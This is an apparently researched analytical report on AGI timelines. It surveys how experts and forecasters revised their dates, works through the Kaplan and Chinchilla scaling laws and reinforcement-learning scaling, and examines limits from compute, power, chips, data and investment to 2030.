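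Hadshar also reports a follow-up survey in which the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when AGI was defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation. The figures are not strictly comparable, because more people answered the follow-up and it offered no reward for accuracy. Even so, many of the superforecasters evidently thought that a machine could pass every test on the list decades before it replaced workers.

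### Scientists who changed their dates

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Days later he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He changed his mind partly because he had come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do, since identical copies can share what each has learned.

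Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, told a United States Senate subcommittee that July that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He cited the progress of recent systems. He and Hinton had both stopped ruling out the next few years, but their ranges were wide, and neither proposed a test for whether the AI they forecast had arrived. Hinton's range ran from 2028 to 2043, which covers most of the dates in the table above.

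More recently, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a Defense One report of 19 November (Croxton, 2026), cites experts who say that superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research and might set off a runaway loop. "As soon as" refers to the early end of the range of possible dates. Someone whose median is 2035 could agree with the claim, so it conflicts with Metaculus less sharply than the headline suggests.

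Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said at a conference in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he cited several mathematical problems that had been open for decades until OpenAI's internal models solved them in a few hours. Turner called AI's abilities "spiky", regarding the models as already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still short on common sense. Success in mathematics is evidence of speed in one field, where a machine can often check the answer, but it would not by itself make a system superintelligent in the general sense.

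Most well-known people have not published a series of comparable forecasts. FutureSearch notes in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) that famous figures in AI rarely make precise predictions and rarely update them. It therefore compiled forecasts from people who had published at least two, using definitions close to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", and acknowledges that the match is a stretch for some of them.

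From 2023 to early 2025, most of the group moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025 several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a revision moved their date earlier. The stronger Metaculus question barely changed until the summer, perhaps because a median of about 1,900 answers shifts only when enough people update theirs.

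Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said forecasts moved later in 2025 because people were realising how uneven AI's performance is. In the same remarks to the Guardian, reported in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, he said that real-world inertia would slow any complete change in society. Only the unevenness bears on when AGI will exist. Inertia is a reason to expect a longer wait between AGI and its effects, so a forecaster who moves an AGI date because of it may be predicting those effects instead.

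### Company leaders

According to 80,000 Hours, the heads of AI companies were predicting in January 2025 that AGI would arrive in two to five years, and had recently shortened their estimates. Their definitions vary so much that the dates are hardly comparable. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably exist within two years, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is an internal target for one line of work and doesn't commit him to a date for AGI. FutureSearch, which also tracks Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, does not list him among those whose timelines shortened or lengthened during 2025.

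Amodei's revision to a later date deserves more attention than another prediction of imminent AGI would. A company raising money benefits when people believe its product will soon transform the economy, so outsiders can discount an early date from its chief executive, but a later date goes against the company's interest. This is still only one revision, and Amodei's previous dates were among the earliest.

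### Those who doubted the approach

According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". His remark was about one scenario and didn't include an alternative date. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence however large they grow. His claim is about language models, so it is compatible with human-level intelligence arriving early through another method.

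Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the most instructive case because he changed his mind about tools he used himself. According to Wiblin (2026), Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, then two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" of programming. The reversal is strong evidence that coding agents had become useful to an expert who had recently dismissed them. It is weaker evidence about AGI. Karpathy had also said in the October interview that AGI was about a decade away, and agents could transform programming even if that estimate is correct.

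Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, opinion was shifting back toward shorter ones. In July 2026 he reviewed the new signs of acceleration and found them impressive but less decisive than they look, because models still struggled with long, messy tasks in the real world. His examples are trials in which AI managers run a café and a shop and have to deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. He lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks as one of the four main unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. People who agree on what AI has achieved in programming and mathematics can still differ by a decade in their forecasts, depending on how quickly they expect that gap to close.

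### Reasons for discount and for weight

Commercial interest can also favour later dates. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of system, so he too gains if investors share his view of language models. People who campaign about the dangers of AI have a reason to stress that AGI is near, whether or not they profit.

A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected technology executives of updating their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same distance away. The pattern is worth watching for, but it does not prove bad faith, because any forecaster who learns little in a year will move the date by roughly a year. The forecast on the weaker Metaculus question stayed about two years away from October 2025 to July 2026, even though its forecasters had no product to sell.

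Herding among forecasters is harder to correct for. In the 2022 tournament, one team justified an early date by citing Metaculus, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and suggested deferring to people who had thought longer about the subject. Metaculus forecasters read the same people. When a dozen experts revise in the same direction within four months, they may have seen the same new models and judged them separately, or they may have been following one another. Either way, their revisions provide far fewer than a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

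Staff at the leading companies, however, see systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours says its main reason for not dismissing the executives is that they can see the next generation of models. It adds that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. This advantage is easy to overstate. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview only about two months before the public heard of it. Such early access can help a good deal with a forecast for the coming year, but it helps much less with a forecast about 2035, because neither insiders nor outsiders have seen the systems on which the answer depends.

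## Scaling laws and whether more training still improves models

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that models will keep improving as developers train them with more computing power. The main quantitative support for this assumption comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs, and developers can use them to estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it.

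The error is the cross-entropy loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for a text is the average over all its tokens (words or word fragments). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that predicted every token perfectly would have a loss of zero.

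### The experiments of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured the loss on text held back from training. The networks' shape hardly affected the loss, but parameters, data and compute each followed a power law with it, meaning that multiplying any one of them by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same amount, as long as the other two weren't in short supply. Each doubling of the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and each tenfold increase in compute, if used efficiently, lowered it by about 11%. The trend showed no sign of bending at the upper end, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

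"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers accordingly built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this was the wrong way to use compute, and that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They varied the amount of data while keeping model size fixed, found the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine compute levels, and fitted a single formula to all the final losses. All three methods supported growing parameters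 and data together.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team trained its models. A training program normally makes large adjustments at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through, the model had not yet benefited from the small final adjustments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also traces the bias towards big models to these unfinished runs. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small. Unlike Hoffmann's team, Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites later analyses that trace another part of the gap to this choice.

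Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher and took about as much compute to train, but it did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than this rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

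### What ten times the compute buys

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *L* is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
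- *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training data.
- *A* and *B* set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Together they make up the reducible error, 0.247. Adding *E* gives a total loss of 1.94.

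Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer who uses ten times the compute and scales parameters and tokens equally multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. This divides the size penalty by 1.48 (3.16 to the power 0.34) and the data penalty by 1.38 (3.16 to the power 0.28). The reducible error falls by about 29%, to 0.175. The table continues the calculation for two more steps.

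| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Fall from previous row | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | – | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 0.072 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 0.051 | 1.814 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 0.036 | 1.778 |

The last step lowers the loss by half as much as the first and needs a hundred times as much additional compute, even though the same formula and constants produced every row. The law includes diminishing returns, so a developer who gets less from each tenfold increase in compute has not necessarily reached a plateau. To show a plateau, one would need to know how much compute went into a model and find either that its loss was clearly higher than the law predicted or that almost no reducible error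 was left.

The constants are reported more precisely than they are known. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. The other was that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which the original team confirmed. The new fit puts *E* at 1.82, α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. With these values, ten times Chinchilla's compute cuts the reducible error by 34%, but that error is smaller to begin with, so the loss falls by 0.053 instead of 0.072. The two estimates of *E* differ by about 0.13, which is more than the gain either fit predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. The remaining room for improvement is therefore poorly known, even for the best-studied scaling law.

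The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data has held up better. The corrected fit agrees with 20 tokens per parameter, while the original constants implied about 70. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

Extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the compute budget in the bottom row of the table is about 200,000 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues used, which was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They also noticed a slight curve in their results that a simple power law doesn't capture, and left it for later work.

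### Why lower error does not directly predict abilities

No formula converts a model's loss into a list of tasks it can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In multi-digit arithmetic, a typical example, scores stayed near zero until models reached a certain size and then rose steeply.

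Rylan Schaeffer, who later led the check on Chinchilla, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model must get all ten right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11%. At 95% per token, that chance reaches 60%. The model improves steadily at each token, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

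This helps explain the jumps, but it is of limited use to forecasters. A proof with one false step fails, and so does a program with one fatal bug, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. Forecasters also can't predict a jump this way unless someone has measured the smoother quantity on that particular task, and most AGI forecasts concern work for which nobody has those measurements.

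### The reported wall and the move to other methods

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Altman responded that there was "no wall".

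These reports relied largely on unnamed employees and on impressions of the models in use. None compared a model's measured loss with the loss that a scaling law predicted for that amount of compute, so readers could not tell a plateau from the diminishing returns that developers should have expected. The reports did show that people inside the laboratories had hoped for larger improvements. OpenAI had by then released o1-preview, and over the next year the laboratories put much of their effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models compute for longer when answering.

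### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large systematic study of the question, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. Every hundred steps they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve in compute *C*:

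*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / [1 + (*C*mid/*C*)ᵏ]

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *R*max is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. If *k* is 1 (an illustrative value), ten times *C*mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%. Beyond that point the pass rate plateaus, and more compute adds almost nothing.

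The pass rate had to level off eventually because it cannot exceed 100%, but the best recipe had a ceiling of about 61%, and the ceiling moved when the team changed the recipe. Calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and larger models also had higher ceilings. A curve that levels off therefore shows the limit of one recipe on one model and one set of problems. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a laboratory could easily mistake a poor recipe for the limit of reinforcement learning.

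Khatri and colleagues also used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run to predict the results of the next 50,000, and the prediction was close. This helps in planning training runs, but long-range forecasts assume that compute will grow by much more than a factor of two.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this levelling-off curve with a log-linear one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. How well each curve predicted later training depended on the training data and the subject of the test. The two curves look similar over a short range but separate at higher compute, where forecasters most need to know which one is right.

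The same team examined whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. They trained two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics. The most common result was that the trained model solved more problems at the first attempt than the original model, but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts. On 240 questions, the larger model's answers used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24.

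Further training may also help models find new solutions. If it only made them more reliable at using solutions they could already find, the gains would eventually run out, and further progress would depend on pre-training. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the larger model had rarely solved, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the original, though 16 answers are too few to prove that the original could never have found it.

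### More computation for each answer

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to make repeated attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 1% chance becomes 63% after a hundred attempts. But this doesn't work on problems that are too hard for the model. If the original model had had a 3.8% chance on every BoxNet puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them in 1,024 attempts. It solved only 34%, because most of the puzzles were so far beyond it that a thousand times the compute did not help. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard for tasks such as legal advice.

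Reasoning models instead write out a longer chain of steps. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used, both during reinforcement learning and while answering. On such a curve, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. The charts had no figures on their compute axes, so outsiders could see the shape of the trend but not how much compute it took.

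A developer pays to train a model once but pays for the compute to run it every time it is used. This difference affects the dates in some forecasts. A system that matched experts only at enormous cost per task might count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, but it would not meet the definitions used by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which both limit the cost.

### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

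In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, with figures that help to settle the dispute over whether scaling had hit a wall. It gives the loss of the company's base models (the models before reinforcement learning) on OpenAI's internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki writes that when the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems.

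The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%. These differences multiply across tokens, so the newer model assigns a correct passage of 100 tokens a probability about three million times higher. This is one reason why a modest change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and reasoning. The main exception was GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, the larger model behind the reports that scaling had hit a wall. Its loss was about as low as that of the much later GPT-5.5,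 so it had made real progress at predicting text, although it disappointed many users.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss rises even though the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that a problem like this explains the shape of the chart. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out. The choice of test data also matters, because adding more code to the training mix lowers the loss on code without necessarily improving the model at anything else.

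Raschka thinks the figures support his view that pre-training never plateaued, but he wishes OpenAI had put training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. OpenAI attributes the fast improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Without compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. They also cannot tell whether the flat years occurred because OpenAI failed to improve its models or because it chose to build models that were cheap to run. The chart is good evidence that pre-training still improves models, but it does not test a scaling law.

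OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not predict which ones. It admits that it does not know the lowest loss possible on its data, and expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because either a fast or a slow fall in loss would fit with rapid progress. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how much each contributed.

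One company, the coding-model start-up Magic, did publish a curve against compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes four training runs, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Error on private code, in bits per byte (a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer), fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then to 0.202 and 0.194. Magic says it matched an open model from DeepSeek with about a fiftieth of the compute. But on all three of its test sets, the last increase in compute brought less than half the gain of the previous one. With Hoffmann's constants, each increase would bring about 70% of the previous gain. Four points from a company advertising its own method cannot show whether the trend is bending, but they don't show unusually steady returns either.

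### Shrinking gains for the money

Ord and other sceptics accept that the curves continue but object to how much compute further improvement requires. On Kaplan's power law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. If each improvement takes many times more compute than the last, progress can look smooth on a logarithmic chart while becoming unaffordable. Whether the money, chips and power will be available is a separate question, but a million-fold increase would quickly exhaust even a generous budget.

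The size of this factor depends on which error one wants to halve. On Hoffmann's formula, halving the reducible error takes only about a hundred times the compute, as the table above shows. Loss is also a poor measure of value, because customers pay for working programs and a small fall in loss may determine whether a program works. Better methods also reduce the compute needed. Chinchilla beat Gopher with no more compute, and even if Magic has exaggerated its savings several times over, they would still be large. The sceptics are right that compute alone is an expensive way to improve a model, but predicting when a slowdown will come also requires an estimate of how fast methods will improve.

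Critics make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model learns from every token of text. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the model wrote up to about 14,000 tokens on a problem and received one score for all of them. Defenders can reply that this score measures exactly the ability the developer wants, while most tokens of ordinary text don't teach that ability.

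Reinforcement learning also began from a very low base. Khatri and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek could have increased that amount about 27 times before it matched pre-training. Laboratories have been scaling up quickly, with more than a tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. Such increases add little to total training compute only while reinforcement learning is a small share of it. Once that share reaches half, another tenfold increase makes the total more than five times larger. Forecasters who extrapolate the gains of 2024 and 2025 should allow for this.

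### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Researchers can repeat the experiments of Cheng and colleagues because the models are open, and Besiroglu and colleagues could correct Hoffmann's fit because its data were visible in a chart. Outsiders cannot check claims about the most capable models in these ways, because OpenAI has not published the training compute behind its loss figures and the test data are its private code. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, did report a comparable result, a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, but this shows only that another company can use the same measure and does not confirm OpenAI's own numbers.

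Outsiders also cannot verify that the advance in mathematics came from the lower loss. The model with a loss of 0.76 may have differed from earlier ones in its reinforcement learning and in the compute it used for each answer. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but those tests measure the combined effect of pre-training, reinforcement learning and compute per answer. Laboratories also choose what to publish, so a large training run that failed might never become public. Anthropic had released no comparable figures when Mowshowitz called on it to do so, and he thought securities law might prevent it from publishing any before mid-December.

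## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing

Even if scaling laws hold, scaling improves models only as fast as developers can obtain more computing power and data. *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI (last updated 5 November 2026), reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Spending on training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these two rates roughly match the growth in compute.

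In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Elon Musk's company xAI had released the model a year earlier, and Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. Developers may well have trained larger models since, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed models after early 2025, and there is no comparable estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview.

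The fivefold trend may therefore have weakened without outsiders noticing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions in passing that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Growth from longer training runs is also nearing its limit. Longer runs provided about a third of the increase in compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely because better methods would appear before they ended.

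### How outsiders estimate compute

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, 6 × parameters × tokens gives the training compute, as it did for Chinchilla. For other models, analysts multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time in seconds.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to check this method. It trained the model for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed the chips would have performed 10²⁶ operations, but the training run used 4 × 10²⁵, so they achieved about 40% of their peak. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, assumes the same 40% for GPT-4. If about 24,000 older chips ran for three and a half months, they performed roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the usual estimate. When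 a developer keeps the training details secret, the number of chips and the duration may both be guesses, and the errors in them multiply.

Analysts can estimate a company's total compute from the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. An H100 chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 1.9 GW could run about 1.1 million of them. But most of OpenAI's computing power came from newer, more efficient chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the total was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. That total covers research, training and serving customers, so it doesn't show how much compute went into any one model.

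### The 2024 study of limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. For each constraint, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer might obtain, and the largest training run that share would allow.

| Constraint | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
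|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits a training run because each step must finish before the next begins, so adding chips cannot keep shortening the run. The study concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030, and that electrical power would be the first limit reached.

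These figures depend on many assumptions, as the power estimate shows. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that saving, and runs to last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI also expected American data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 30 GW available for AI. One company might get a third of this and put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one run.

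The study covered only what was technically feasible, not whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Its ranges are also very wide, and the highest figure for data is more than 3,000 times the lowest. The recent trend would overshoot the study's central estimate, that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), fivefold annual growth until 2030 would multiply training compute by about 3,000. Applied to Grok 4, that gives 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over seven times the central estimate. Growth at that rate would pass the estimate in the spring of 2029.

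### Electricity

Companies have found power faster than the study expected. Its central assumption was that the capacity of American AI data centres would grow by about 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by then. Together, the two companies might exceed the study's figure for the whole country, although some of their capacity may be abroad. OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

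Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast in a joint paper that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. AI companies split their power about equally between training, experiments and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. With 12 GW in total, OpenAI would have about 4 GW for training, at the bottom of the forecast range.

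The largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI says a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Any company that wants 6 GW at one site by 2030 must therefore start building by about 2028. The alternative is to link several sites.

### Chips and memory

In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. By the end of 2025, customers had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s. If sales keep growing at the same rate, that total will pass two billion by the end of 2030. The study's central estimate for one training run, 100 million, would be about a twentieth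 of it.

Prices suggest that suppliers are struggling to keep up. In spring 2026 Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year by $10 billion. Mark Zuckerberg attributed most of the increase to more expensive components, especially memory, according to InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026). Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion, 130% more than the year before. Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) attributes about $25 billion of that to component costs. Without them, Microsoft's spending would have roughly doubled, so growth in spending overstates growth in computing capacity.

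Larger orders also take longer to deliver. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using its results. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years. The trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but if investors wait to see the returns from each stage before they fund the next, it would arrive around 2035.

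So far, some projects have gone faster than this argument implies. The same article expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction, but Hyperion has at least not fallen behind schedule. Chip factories are a harder test, because orders large enough to require many new ones have only just begun.

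### Training data

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of distinct text. Developers may run short sooner than its ranges suggest, because many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their parameters for each token. This saves compute but makes the models hungrier for data. If a developer uses *r* tokens per active parameter and *C* FLOP of compute, the number of tokens is

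*D* = √(*C* × *r* / 6).

A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 115 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens per parameter, which raises the total to 400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before filtering, and two leading open models of 2025 were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss, though a reader of the post pointed out that the experiments behind this rule used less than one trillion tokens. At 240 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, more than five repetitions of the best text would supply.

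Models can produce some of the missing data. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes the usual method, in which a model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the next model on the correct solutions. A shortage of web text is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2024, though it could still matter in fields where no program can check the answer.

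### Capital

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how much companies would invest. In May 2026 the market research firm TrendForce expected nine large cloud companies to spend $830 billion on capital investment that year. By October it expected $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts had raised their 2027 estimates for five American companies by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33%.

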